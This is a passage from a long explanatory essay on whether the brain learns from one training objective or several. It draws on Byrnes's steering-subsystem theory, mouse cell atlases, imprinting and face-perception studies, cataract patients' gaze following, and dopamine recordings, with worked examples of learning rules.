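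A later study, *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025), compares two similar networks that learn to predict what happens next in a scene. The network that first learned simpler concepts, such as whether something is animate, had an advantage. This supports learning in stages, though it can't show that infants' brains contain these particular teaching signals. In *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages*, infants' accuracy at following gaze differed between horizontal and vertical directions, as a robot model had predicted. The paper concludes that a basic learning mechanism with well-structured input may be enough to explain gaze following. If so, the order in which infants learn comes partly from the world around them rather than from a series of innate objectives.

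### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the brain's innate teaching signals come from what he calls the steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It contains reflexes and drives that evolution has specified in some detail. The rest of the brain, which makes up over 90% of its volume in humans, is the learning subsystem. This includes the cortex, the hippocampus (important for memory), the striatum (which helps select actions) and the cerebellum (which helps coordinate movement). Byrnes thinks these parts produce nothing useful at first, like an artificial network with random connections, and improve as signals from the steering subsystem guide their learning.

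In an essay in Asterisk explaining Byrnes's theory, Marblestone writes that humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure. According to the theory, they learn different things because their steering subsystems reward different things. These rewards also arrive long before any effect on survival or reproduction. A young animal couldn't learn from those effects in time, so evolution has made food, warmth, play and exploration rewarding in themselves.

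The steering subsystem has to detect some events without help from the cortex. For example, a mouse runs away from a dark shape expanding overhead, because it may be a hawk. The genes can't wire this reaction to the right neurons in the visual cortex, because experience determines which neurons there respond to expanding shapes. But mammals have a second, largely innate visual system in the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem. It responds to simple cues to motion, faces and threats, and Byrnes thinks it provides what the steering subsystem needs for both reflexes and teaching signals.

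This leaves the problem of how innate drives can respond to things that evolution never anticipated. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, even though his hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors, probably mostly in and around the striatum, connect learned concepts to innate drives. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the one that produces goosebumps or the one that produces crying.

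A standard learning rule illustrates the idea. Suppose a rat's steering subsystem makes it freeze when it smells a cat. Let s be 1 when this happens and 0 when it doesn't. Two learned neurons feed the assessor, one active when the rat hears rustling and the other when a lamp is on. The assessor's prediction p is the sum of the active neurons' weights, and after each occasion the weight of every active neuron changes by half of s − p. Both weights start at 0.

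If the rat hears rustling and smells a cat while the lamp is on, the weights for rustling and the lamp both rise to 0.5. If the lamp then comes on alone and nothing happens, its weight falls to 0.25. If the rat next hears rustling with the lamp off and smells a cat again, the weight for rustling rises to 0.75. The assessor gradually learns to connect an innate fear to the sound of rustling, although the steering subsystem has no representation of that sound.

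This rule uses gradient descent to reduce the squared error of each assessor's prediction, so each assessor has its own training objective. Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of assessors. They could all use the same rule and still learn different things, because the steering subsystem gives each a different signal to predict. One assessor predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, but the others predict reactions that may have nothing to do with reward.

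The steering subsystem can also use these predictions, so the rat may freeze at a rustle before it smells anything. But if the prediction causes the freezing signal, the signal will seem to confirm the prediction, and the rat might never learn that the rustling has become harmless. Byrnes therefore supposes that the steering subsystem sometimes defers to the assessor and sometimes overrides it using its own senses. The theory needs a precise account of when it does each, and Marblestone acknowledges that neither the biology nor the algorithm is fully worked out.

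In one of his best-developed examples, Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus contains circuits that trigger laughter when an animal detects slight danger but is basically safe, as when someone tickles it. A Thought Assessor could then learn which more complicated situations lead to laughter, which would explain how people progress from peekaboo to jokes. Marblestone cites experiments on tickled rats as evidence for the innate circuits, but they don't show that an assessor exists. Showing that would require finding neurons that learn to predict one particular innate reaction, then changing what the animal learns by altering the signal for that reaction.

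### What the variety of cells shows

The theory predicts that the brain's two subsystems differ in anatomy. A general-purpose learner can consist of many copies of the same circuit, but a collection of separate drives and reflexes should need many specialized parts. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) argues that recent mouse brain atlases fit this prediction. The paper is a review that has not yet passed peer review, and it takes the division into two subsystems from Byrnes, but the atlases are independent of his theory.

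These atlases group cells by which genes are active in them. For one atlas, published in 2023, Yao and colleagues sorted about four million cells into 5,322 clusters. Chen and Macosko report that the variety of cell types is greatest deep in the brain, in the hypothalamus, thalamus, brainstem and pallidum (a group of structures beneath the cortex). Different parts of the cortex mostly contain the same types in slightly different proportions. Researchers had long expected to find the most variety in the cortex, and one estimate in 2004 put the number of cell types there as high as 1,000.

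Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law, T = cNᵏ, where N is the number of neurons in a region, T is the number of cell types, and c and k are constants. They describe k as below 1 for learning regions and above 1 for steering regions. For example, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many types if k were 0.5, and about 250 times as many if k were 1.2. Types can't keep increasing faster than neurons indefinitely, since a region can't have more types than neurons.

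This comparison between regions of the mouse brain can't by itself show how evolution enlarged them, so Chen and Macosko also cite evidence that the human cortex expanded because the cells that produce its neurons multiplied more, and that learning structures have kept similar numbers of cell types over evolutionary time. They see the many cell types of the steering subsystem as implementing the animal's reward function.

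The cell counts don't support that last step. In Chen and Macosko's own example, swallowing, a brainstem circuit has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while monitoring breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway. This circuit needs specialized cells, but it doesn't have to train the cortex. The brainstem and hypothalamus control hundreds of such action patterns and also regulate temperature, sleep and thirst. We would expect them to contain many kinds of cell even if they did nothing else. The retina also has dozens of cell types, which carry out particular visual computations, and nobody takes their variety as evidence that the eye contains a reward function.

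Experiments that stimulate cells are more informative. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which activating specific groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or the effects of social isolation. This links drives to cell types, but a mouse that drinks while an experimenter activates its thirst cells may be reacting without learning anything. A better test would activate the cells only when the mouse is in one corner of its cage, and then end the stimulation. If the mouse kept avoiding that corner for days, it must have learned from the activity. Researchers would then have to find out which connections had changed, because the learning might have altered one circuit and left most of the cortex unchanged.

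Chen and Macosko also suggest a way for objectives to change with age. Puberty, body fat and social dominance alter the relative strengths of innate drives, and Chen and Macosko compare this to updating a variable in a program rather than training a network. If they are right, an adolescent's cortex could begin to learn different things, with the same learning rule, because the steering subsystem has begun to reward them.

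### Imprinting, faces and song

A newly hatched duckling learns to recognize a parent and follow it. Marblestone and colleagues think the duckling then uses its memory of the parent to set goals that help it learn other skills, such as foraging. Its objective would change from finding something that qualifies as a parent to staying near one particular bird.

Experiments on chicks have separated learned preferences from unlearned ones. *Interaction between acquired preferences and developing predispositions during imprinting* (Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn, 1985) describes showing some chicks a rotating red box and others a stuffed jungle fowl. Chicks tested two hours later tended to prefer the object they had seen. Chicks tested after a day leaned more towards the fowl, even if they had seen only the box. They had been in the dark until the test, so they can't have learned this from seeing a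 hen. Some innate preference seems to have developed after hatching and combined with the learned one. This is good evidence that what attracts a chick changes with age, but not that the change supplies a new objective for learning.

Human babies also have an early bias toward face-like patterns. Infants look longer at dots arranged like a face than at the same dots upside down, as *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* notes. Some researchers have reported a similar response before birth, though others question their methods. In *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991) found that newborns turned further to follow a moving face-like pattern than a scrambled one, and that this tendency weakened in the second month. Older infants come to prefer real faces to face-like patterns. Between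 3 and 30 months, children watching videos also look increasingly at hands that are doing something complicated. We'd expect this order if a crude innate cue started the learning, but better eyesight and more experience could also produce it.

To find out how much face perception depends on experience, Yoichi Sugita kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (2008). When he then showed them photographs, they preferred faces to other objects and could tell individual faces apart, whether human or monkey. He next let each monkey see only human faces or only monkey faces for a month. The monkeys became good at distinguishing the kind they had seen and had trouble with the other kind. These results fit an innate interest in faces that experience later narrows.

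In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, Arcaro and colleagues (2017) concluded instead that looking at faces isn't innate. They scanned the brains of monkeys that had grown up without seeing faces and found none of the patches of visual cortex that normally respond most strongly to faces. The monkeys did have patches for other categories, and the map of the visual field in their cortex was normal. They also didn't look preferentially at faces, whereas ordinary monkeys did so even before their face patches had appeared. Arcaro and colleagues think young monkeys look at whatever matters in their surroundings, and that where they look determines which patches form.

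In both studies, seeing faces shaped how monkeys processed them, and the remaining conflict may be partly due to the studies' different measures. A monkey could tell two photographed faces apart without having a distinct face patch, so Sugita's discrimination results are compatible with Arcaro's scans. The looking results are harder to reconcile, since one group of deprived monkeys preferred faces and the other didn't. This conflict affects the model of gaze, because Ullman and colleagues gave their program a working face detector from the start and cited Sugita's study in support. If Arcaro and colleagues are right, a baby may first have to learn what faces look like, perhaps from whoever feeds it.

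*Gaze following requires early visual experience* (Zohary, Harari and colleagues, 2022) tests the same model more directly. It describes 19 Ethiopian children who had been nearly blind from dense cataracts in both eyes since early infancy and had surgery at about age 11 on average. Before surgery, most could see roughly which way a head was turned but not where the eyes were pointing. Afterwards, those who took part in the main test could see both.

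In this test, a face appeared on a screen and turned either its head or only its eyes to one side. A balloon appeared 300 milliseconds later, and the child had to touch it as fast as possible. A child whose attention follows the gaze should be quicker when the balloon appears on the side the face turned or looked toward. When the head turned, the late-treated children were 60 milliseconds faster on that side, compared with 42 for children with normal sight. When only the eyes moved, the sighted children were 52 milliseconds faster and the late-treated children only 1.5, which is not a reliable effect. Blurred vision can't explain this, because the sighted children saw pictures blurrier than anything the patients saw after surgery. Another group, who had cataract surgery within months of birth, were 40 milliseconds faster when only the eyes moved.

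The model produces a similar pattern. Even with very blurred video, more than 60% of the mover events it detected were real contacts between hand and object, and it could learn gaze from head direction. Zohary and colleagues argue that the late-treated children learned to follow heads this way before surgery, but that by the time they could see eyes clearly, they no longer had the internal guidance needed to learn about them. Three children they tested before surgery followed heads but not eyes, which fits this account, but the sample is very small.

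Songbirds provide clear evidence that a brain can produce its own teaching signal. A young zebra finch memorizes an older male's song and then practises thousands of times, with no food reward for good notes, until its own song resembles the one it memorized. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar and colleagues (2016) played distorting sounds over part of a finch's song on some renditions, so that the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake. Neurons that deliver dopamine to a region specialized for song fired less after a distorted syllable, and fired more when a syllable that was often distorted was left undistorted. The size of the response depended on how likely the distortion was, so the neurons were signalling whether the song had gone better or worse than the bird's brain predicted.

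*Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship* (Roeser et al., 2023) reports that when a male sings to a female, the responses to errors in his song become weaker and the same pathway responds to her calls. Marblestone, in Asterisk, interprets this as the brain turning off its corrections when it is time to perform. He also thinks that something like a Thought Assessor compares the song with the memory of the tutor. The recordings show that the brain evaluates the song, but they don't identify the circuit that makes the comparison. They also show that a teaching signal can switch to a different standard, which a theory of objectives that change with age requires. But this switch happens when a female arrives, so it doesn't show that getting older has the same effect.

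### Has the objective changed?

A brain can learn different things at different ages without any change in its objective. In gradient descent, each update to a network's weights depends on the loss function, the current input, what the network has already learned and the learning rate, which scales the update. If learning changes with age, any of these could be the cause.

Zohary and colleagues attribute the late-treated children's results to the loss of internal guidance, but other explanations are possible. Unlike children with normal sight, these children didn't look longer at people's eyes than at the nose and mouth, so even with the original teaching signal intact, they would have had less chance to connect eye position with the object someone was touching. Their visual circuits might also have become less able to change, which would correspond to a small η. And since they could already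 judge gaze fairly well from the head, they may have had few errors left to learn from, in which case they would have learned little even if the loss function was still active.

A change in the direction of learning is better evidence of a new objective than a change in its speed. Suppose a connection has a strength of 0.5 and an infant's objective pushes it towards 1. A lower learning rate would only slow that movement. If the connection starts to move towards 0 even though the input and the rest of the network are the same, the objective has changed. In a real brain, some connections may lose their flexibility before others, which can also alter the overall direction of learning. So researchers would need to show that the connections can still learn what they used to learn if given the right teaching signal.

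A theorist could still treat hormone levels as variables in one fixed objective, as with hunger and thirst, and no experiment could rule that description out. But experiments can test whether young and older animals learn different things from the same experience, and whether a change in the teaching signal causes the difference.

For the children with late surgery, researchers could divide new patients into three groups and show them films of people picking up objects. One group would watch ordinary films. Another would watch films that briefly brighten the person's eyes just before the hand touches the object, so that the children look at the eyes at that moment. The third group would also see the brightened eyes, but would guess where the person was looking and find out whether they were right. All three groups would then take the balloon test, with the balloon equally likely to appear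 on either side so that deliberately following the gaze wouldn't help.

If brightening the eyes were enough, the children's internal teaching signal would still work, and they would have lacked only the right input. If they needed to be told the answers, their connections could still change but the internal signal no longer worked, as Zohary and colleagues' explanation predicts. If even that failed, the most likely cause would be reduced plasticity, especially if the same children could learn to shift their attention just as automatically in response to a new cue, such as a coloured dot on the cheek. Learning the new cue would suggest that the circuits that deal with eyes had lost flexibility, rather than the brain as a whole.

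## Do dopamine recordings show one teaching signal or several?

In animals, researchers can directly record dopamine, a likely teaching signal. Certain neurons in the midbrain release this chemical widely, especially in the striatum. Since the 1990s, the standard theory has been that these neurons all send the same signal, the reward prediction error, and that the synapses they reach change in response to it.

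### A single broadcast

According to this theory, an animal learns a value V for each situation, which is its prediction of the total reward to come, with later rewards discounted. Whenever it moves from an old situation to a new one, the error is

δ = R + γV(new) − V(old)

where R is the reward it has just received and γ is the discount factor. If δ is positive, things have gone better than the animal expected, so it raises V(old) and becomes more likely to repeat what it did.

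Suppose a rat hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets water worth 1. Let γ be 1, start all values at 0, and let the rat change V(old) by half of δ at each step. The tone comes at random moments, so the value just before it stays at 0. The errors are then:

| | Tone | Light | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second trial | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third trial | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
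| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the first trial, only the water produces an error, which raises the light's value to 0.5. On the second, the light produces an error of 0.5, which raises the tone's value to 0.25. Eventually the tone produces the whole error and the water produces none. If the water then does not come, the error at the moment it was due is −1.

Dopamine often follows this pattern. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (Bernklau, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which dopamine rises at first with the reward and later with the cue that predicts it. The paper also cites optogenetic experiments, which use light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off, as evidence that these signals cause learning.

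Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* that researchers traditionally thought such a signal had to be uniform. If the brain puts food and water on a common scale, its error in predicting value on that scale is a single number, δ. The anatomy seemed to fit, because each dopamine neuron branches over a large area of the striatum. If all the synapses there receive the same δ, they all change so as to increase the same total reward, so a uniform signal looked like evidence for a single objective.

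A uniform dopamine signal would be evidence only about the circuits that learn from dopamine. The cortex, for example, could learn to predict sounds by a rule that doesn't use δ. If the signal varies, there may still be a single objective, depending on where the variation comes from.

### What individual neurons respond to

Early experiments used simple tasks with little besides cues and rewards. Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues (2019), in *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons*, gave 20 mice a harder task. Each mouse ran on a ball through a virtual T-shaped maze. White towers appeared briefly on its left and right, and it got water if it turned towards the side with more towers. The researchers recorded 303 dopamine neurons through a lens implanted in the brain. Nearly all were in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), one of the two main places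 in the midbrain where dopamine neurons are found.

Most of the neurons (232) responded to the reward. Some neurons, including some of those 232, responded to other variables: 137 to how the mouse was moving or which way it was facing, 95 to the outcome of the previous trial, 91 to the mouse's position in the maze, 77 to the towers, and 69 to whether the mouse was going to choose correctly. Engelhard and colleagues sorted the neurons into five groups, each dominated by a different variable while the mouse ran down the maze. Neurons in the same group tended to lie near one another, and all five groups contained neurons that responded to reward.

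The reward responses fit the classical theory moderately well. They were larger after difficult trials and after a mistake on the previous trial, when a mouse should expect less reward, but the differences were only about a tenth of the usual variation between trials. The neurons also had more in common than their specialities suggest. Task events explained 26% of the variation in a neuron's activity, and adding the activity of its neighbours raised this to 51%. So the neurons may broadcast a shared signal, with a good deal of variation specific to each neuron.

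Avvisati and colleagues recorded 52 dopamine neurons in mice that heard a tone and got a reward two seconds after it began. Sixteen of the neurons encoded the reward, 17 encoded licking, and 20 encoded nothing the researchers measured. Unlike Engelhard and colleagues, Avvisati's team found no clear map in the midbrain of what the neurons encoded. The neurons differed more by which part of the striatum they probably supplied. Those that seemed to supply its outer parts still responded to a reward that the mice fully expected, while those that seemed to supply the dorsomedial striatum, its upper inner part, did not. Recordings from dopamine fibres in the striatum of four other mice showed largely the same pattern. Under the classical theory, none of these neurons should respond to a fully expected reward, because the error is then 0 (see the table above), so only some of them fit the theory.

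Bernklau and colleagues found a different mismatch. Their mice had to work out from sounds which of two spouts to lick, under rules that changed without warning. As the mice improved, the dopamine response to reward fell in all three recorded parts of the striatum, which the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that the response to the sounds will rise, but that response didn't rise consistently.

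None of these recordings shows that the unusual responses cause learning. Engelhard and colleagues suggest that a movement-related signal might make the mouse more likely to repeat the movement, or might just make the current movement more vigorous.

### How one reward could produce varied signals

The Transmitter reports that when Engelhard brought his confusing data to the Princeton theorist Nathaniel Daw, Daw advised him to fit them to the standard model. That advice seems reasonable given the models that Liebana, Fritsche and Lak (2024) describe in *Dopaminergic computations for perceptual decisions*. In these models, all dopamine neurons receive the same information about reward, but each computes its error from only some features of the situation.

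In a simple example, one dopamine neuron receives input about sights and another receives input about sounds. A light comes on, then a tone starts, and both last until water arrives. The rat has learned that the light is worth 0.6 and the tone 0.2. When the light comes on, the first neuron signals 0.6 and the second signals 0. When the tone starts, the first signals 0 and the second 0.2. The water is worth 1, and each neuron's signal includes half of that, so the first signals 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and the second 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The two signals add up to 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.2, which matches the classical formula, although someone who recorded only these two neurons would conclude that one responds mainly to lights and the other to tones. If dopamine from many neurons mixes before it reaches the synapses, the rat learns just as it would from a single broadcast signal.

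This account explains why the neurons in Engelhard's study responded differently from one another while the mice were running but similarly when the water came. It also predicts how the neurons should respond to towers. A tower on the side that already has more towers makes the mouse more likely to choose correctly, and a tower on the other side makes it less likely. A neuron that computes part of a reward prediction error should therefore respond more strongly to a tower on the side with more, even if both towers appear on the neuron's preferred side. A simple response to sights would not predict this difference. A later reanalysis of the same recordings found the difference, on average, in the neurons that responded to towers. The result supports a common reward objective, at least for those neurons, but provides much less evidence about the ones that responded to movement.

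*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports that the dopamine neurons supplying the dorsomedial striatum respond to visual features. The paper notes that the feature-specific account can explain these responses, since this part of the striatum receives input from the visual cortex, but that they could also come from the superior colliculus. Byrnes's theory places the colliculus in the steering subsystem, so if the responses do come from there, an innate circuit might be influencing what the striatum learns before the animal has any experience of the reward.

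In another account, dopamine neurons all learn about the same reward, but some make more optimistic predictions than others. Suppose a neuron raises its prediction by α₊ times the error when the error is positive, and lowers it by α₋ times the error's size when the error is negative. If the reward is 0 or 10 drops with equal probability, the prediction settles at 10α₊/(α₊ + α₋). A neuron with equal rates settles at 5 drops. One that learns three times as fast from positive errors settles at 7.5, and one that learns three times as fast from negative errors settles at 2.5. When 6 drops arrive, the three errors are 1, −1.5 and 3.5, so the same reward is better than two of the neurons predicted and worse than the other predicted. Together, the predictions describe the whole distribution of rewards, which a single average can't do. Strictly speaking, each neuron has its own training objective,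 because each weighs its errors differently, but all the objectives concern the same reward.

Avvisati and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their recordings. The simulated neurons for the outer striatum consistently underestimated rewards, whereas those for the dorsomedial striatum and the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region lower down, made better predictions than a mixture of all the neurons. But differences in optimism can't be the whole explanation. The mice had learned to expect a perfectly reliable reward, and if the reward is always 10 drops, the rule above eventually brings every neuron's prediction to 10, whatever its two rates. Optimism also doesn't explain why a neuron would respond to the mouse's speed.

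### Errors that stay separate

The striatum has one teaching signal if the errors of different neurons mix, and several if each error reaches only certain synapses, even though all the errors depend on the same water. These arrangements would lead to different learning. Suppose a rat already knows that a tone predicts water worth 1, and an experimenter adds a light. With one shared error, the rat fully expects the water from the tone, so δ is 0 and it learns nothing about the light, an effect psychologists call blocking. If sights have their own error, that error is 1 because no sight has yet predicted the water, so the light gains value too.

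*Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere and colleagues, 2025) found signs of such separate errors in mice. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. Of 40 mice, 30 learned to choose correctly at least 70% of the time, typically after about 19 days. Some learned what to do for patterns on both sides. Others learned only about patterns on one side, say the right, and made the opposite choice whenever they saw nothing there. This works because a pattern that isn't on the right is usually on the left. The direction a mouse favoured in the first days predicted which strategy it used weeks later.

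The researchers recorded dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part, throughout this training. In the one-sided mice, dopamine there responded to patterns on the side they had learned about and hardly at all to the others, even on days when the mice were equally accurate on both sides. If a mouse is right 80% of the time on each side, a complete reward prediction error would be 0.2 when the water came, whichever side the pattern had been on. An error based only on the patterns the mouse uses would be much larger after a pattern it ignores, because no visual cue it uses would have predicted the water. The recorded responses to water were small after patterns the mouse used and large after the others, which fits the second kind of error.

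Liebana and colleagues then tested what mice learn from this dopamine. In five trained one-sided mice, they stimulated the dopamine fibres in this region after wrong choices. The mice became less accurate, but only for patterns on the side they had learned about. When the researchers instead gave water after wrong choices, the mice changed their behaviour for all patterns and on trials with no pattern. Dopamine in this region therefore does not have the same effect as reward. The researchers also suppressed the dopamine in five other mice throughout training. These mice's accuracy stayed near 50%, but they still developed a preferred side and responded faster over time.

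The recordings are stronger evidence for separate errors than the stimulation results are. Water affects the whole brain, whereas the light reached the dopamine fibres of only one region. If that region mainly connects patterns to choices, stimulating it would have a selective effect even if it normally received the same broadcast as other regions. But a uniform broadcast can't explain why responses to water differed when accuracy was equal.

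To account for both results, Liebana and colleagues built an artificial network with two layers of adjustable connections. The first layer reduces the square of the complete reward prediction error. In the second layer, the connections that carry the patterns reduce the square of an error based on the patterns alone. The connections that carry everything constant, such as the sound that starts each trial, reduce the square of a third error. A version with a single error reproduced how the mice learned but not the difference between dopamine and water. The successful network has three training objectives but one source of reward, so it is compatible with both the view that the brain optimizes many objectives and the view that it optimizes one.

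Fruit flies have a more obvious anatomical basis for separate signals. The mushroom body, a learning centre in the insect brain, is divided into compartments supplied by different dopamine neurons. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* notes that most research on these neurons has concerned how flies learn to approach some smells and avoid others. The paper compares the compartments to parts of the mammalian striatum, which also receive dopamine from different types of neuron.

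Separate compartments for good and bad outcomes could hold the positive and negative parts of one number, so they don't necessarily mean separate objectives. They let a fly adapt more flexibly, like Vamplew and colleagues' rat, which remembers salt and water separately. If a smell had come with both sugar and a shock, the fly could lose only the memory of the shock and approach the smell again.

### A teaching signal without reward

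All the signals described so far involve reward in some way, so a theorist can treat them as parts of one objective. The finches whose dopamine neurons respond to errors in song are a partial exception, though a theorist could count a good note as a reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes a signal in the tail of the striatum, at the back, that appears not to involve reward.

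The mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, and went to a port on the left or right for water. In the ventral (lower) striatum, dopamine rose with reward and fell when there was none. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. Dopamine there barely responded to the outcome, and it didn't change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than usual.

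Greenstreet and colleagues think the tail receives an action prediction error, the difference between what the mouse does and what the circuit predicted it would do. In a simple version, the error is 1 − P, where P is the probability the circuit assigned to the action the mouse took. If the mouse goes left after an unfamiliar sound and P was 0.5, the error is 0.5. If the circuit then raises P by half the error, to 0.75, the next left turn after that sound produces an error of 0.25. The calculation is the same whether or not the mouse finds water.

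Several findings fit this formula. The dopamine response in the tail shrank as the mice learned, and changes in how they moved didn't account for most of the decline. The response was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the response to the same movement grew again. A signal for movement alone would not have changed with the sound.

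To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain as the mouse made its choice, on trials when the sound indicated the opposite side. Over a session, the mice came to choose the opposite side more often. They showed no such bias on the stimulated trials, so the stimulation wasn't just pushing them to one side. It also didn't make mice move in an open arena, which counts against the view that dopamine here drives movement directly. Stimulation at the moment of the outcome had no effect, and the mice neither sought nor avoided a place where they received it. The pattern reversed in a free-choice task, where stimulating the ventral striatum made mice favour the port where they received it and stimulating the tail did not.

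The choice of which mice to include weakens the evidence from the recordings but not from the stimulation. Greenstreet and colleagues left out eight mice whose recordings showed responses to reward, reasoning that earlier studies had found none in the tail and that the fibres had probably missed it. They examined six of these brains to check, but choosing recordings partly by whether they respond to reward still makes it less surprising that the remaining ones don't. The tail also responds to threats such as puffs of air, including in the mice that showed action errors, and the researchers suggest that two kinds of dopamine neuron may supply it. A threat can count as negative reward, but an action error can't, because it is the same for a good action and a bad one that the circuit predicted equally well.

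The action error is hard to fit under a single reward objective because it doesn't contain R. The feature-specific and distributional accounts divide up or reweigh an error that does, so at least some of their signals must change when R changes. The action error instead serves the objective of accurately predicting the mouse's own behaviour. A mouse that always turned left would meet that objective perfectly but miss half its water. In a simulation, Greenstreet and colleagues found that a learner with only action errors never mastered the task, because it kept repeating its own random choices.

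A defender of reward maximization can reply that the signal is useful because the mouse also learns from reward. The simulated learner that had both action and reward prediction errors did better than one with reward prediction errors alone. Its reward system first learned which choice went with which sound, and the other system then made the successful choices habitual. Real mice showed a similar order. Switching off neurons in the tail had no significant effect early in training, but had a consistent effect once the mice were right more than 65% of the time. Mice that lacked dopamine in the tail learned more slowly and never became as accurate. Silver and colleagues could call predicting one's own actions a subgoal that serves reward maximization. That would explain why the circuit is useful, but the circuit would still have a training objective other than reward.

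Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, found that dopamine neurons in rats fired more when extra drops of a reward arrived and also when the flavour of the expected drops changed. If the rats liked both flavours equally, the classical reward prediction error for a change of flavour is 0. Learning which flavour to expect could still help a rat get more reward later, for example if it tired of one of them. Here too, the rat may gain reward by learning from an error that isn't measured in reward.

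A direct test would separate repetition from reward without any stimulation. An experimenter could introduce two new sounds among the ordinary trials. Only the left port would open after the first sound and only the right after the second, and no water would follow either sound. Later, both ports would open after each sound. If the mouse learns only from errors about reward, it should not prefer the side it had practised for that sound. If it also learns from action errors, it should tend to choose that side, and blocking dopamine in the tail during practice should remove the preference.

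## Can one objective produce different cortical areas?

Researchers know which cells release dopamine, so they can record that teaching signal directly. They know much less about the signals that train the visual cortex, so they have to study its objectives indirectly. They train artificial networks on different objectives, show the networks and an animal the same pictures, and see which network responds most like the animal's brain.

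Much of this work concerns two chains of visual areas. The ventral stream runs along the underside of the brain and helps an animal recognize objects. The dorsal stream runs above it and helps the animal perceive motion and guide its movements. Theorists who believe the brain optimizes many objectives would expect each stream to have its own. If a network can develop both streams from a single objective, their existence is much weaker evidence for many objectives.

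### How to compare a network with a brain

A network's units don't correspond one to one with an animal's neurons, so researchers often measure how similar the responses to different stimuli are within each system, then compare those similarities. Suppose an experimenter shows three clips: a running dog, a running cat and a sitting dog. In one brain area, the responses to the two running animals have a similarity of 0.8, the responses to the two dogs 0.3, and the responses to the running cat and the sitting dog 0.1. In one layer of a network, the same pairs have similarities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The numbers differ but their order is the same, so Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1. Another layer responds more to shape than to movement and gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Its ranking agrees with the brain area's in two of the three comparisons between pairs and disagrees in one,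 so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

Researchers call this method representational similarity analysis. In the other common method, they find the weighted sum of a network's units that best matches a neuron's responses to some pictures, then test whether the same sum predicts the neuron's responses to new ones. *STSBench* (2026), which presents recordings from the dorsal stream of monkeys, recounts the early success of this second method. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognize objects predicted activity well in the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level area of the ventral stream. Later studies found that early layers of such networks predicted early visual areas and later layers predicted higher ones. It was natural to infer that the ventral stream's objective is something like recognizing objects, and that the dorsal stream must have a different one.

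### Separate costs for separate streams

Scholte, Losch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*, developed this inference into a theory, starting from Marblestone and colleagues' proposal that the brain has many cost functions. They argue that related tasks can use the same neurons, whereas unrelated tasks need different features, especially late in processing. Recognizing a cup and reaching for it are mostly unrelated, since recognition should ignore the cup's location, while reaching depends on it. If the brain also keeps its connections short, neurons that serve the same task will cluster into a pathway. They think the same reasoning applies within each pathway. For example, the area that responds most to faces might have its own cost function, perhaps one that starts from an innate face detector.

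They tested part of this theory on two networks, using about half a million photographs, each with a three-letter label printed on it. One network learned two related tasks, naming the exact kind of object and its broader category. The other learned to name the exact kind of object and the printed label, which are largely unrelated. Both learned well, with the correct kind of object missing from their five best guesses for about 15% of pictures, compared with 98% by chance. The researchers then estimated how much each unit contributed to each task by averaging out its activity and measuring how the network's answers changed.

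In the network trained on related tasks, most units contributed about equally to both tasks. In the network trained on unrelated tasks, units in later layers tended to serve one task or the other, as the theory predicts. The two tasks also shared less of the first layer than Scholte and colleagues expected, perhaps because reading letters requires detecting little besides horizontal and vertical lines.

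This experiment shows that separate tasks can divide a network, but Scholte and colleagues didn't compare the networks with recordings from a brain, and neither task involved action. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the exact cost functions of the two streams, and that "vision for action" is only a summary of many smaller tasks. Above all, the experiment doesn't show that a network needs separate tasks in order to divide.

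### Two pathways that learn from one prediction

Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021), in *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, tested whether it does. Their networks learned from videos of people performing actions, without any labels. A network received part of a video and predicted its own internal response to what came next. In this kind of learning, the network has to pick out the true continuation from a set of alternatives. If it gives the true continuation a score of s₀ and the alternatives scores of s₁, s₂ and so on, the loss is

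−ln[e^(s₀) / (e^(s₀) + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)]

With three alternatives and equal scores, the loss is 1.39. If the true continuation scores 2 and the three alternatives score 0, the loss falls to 0.34.

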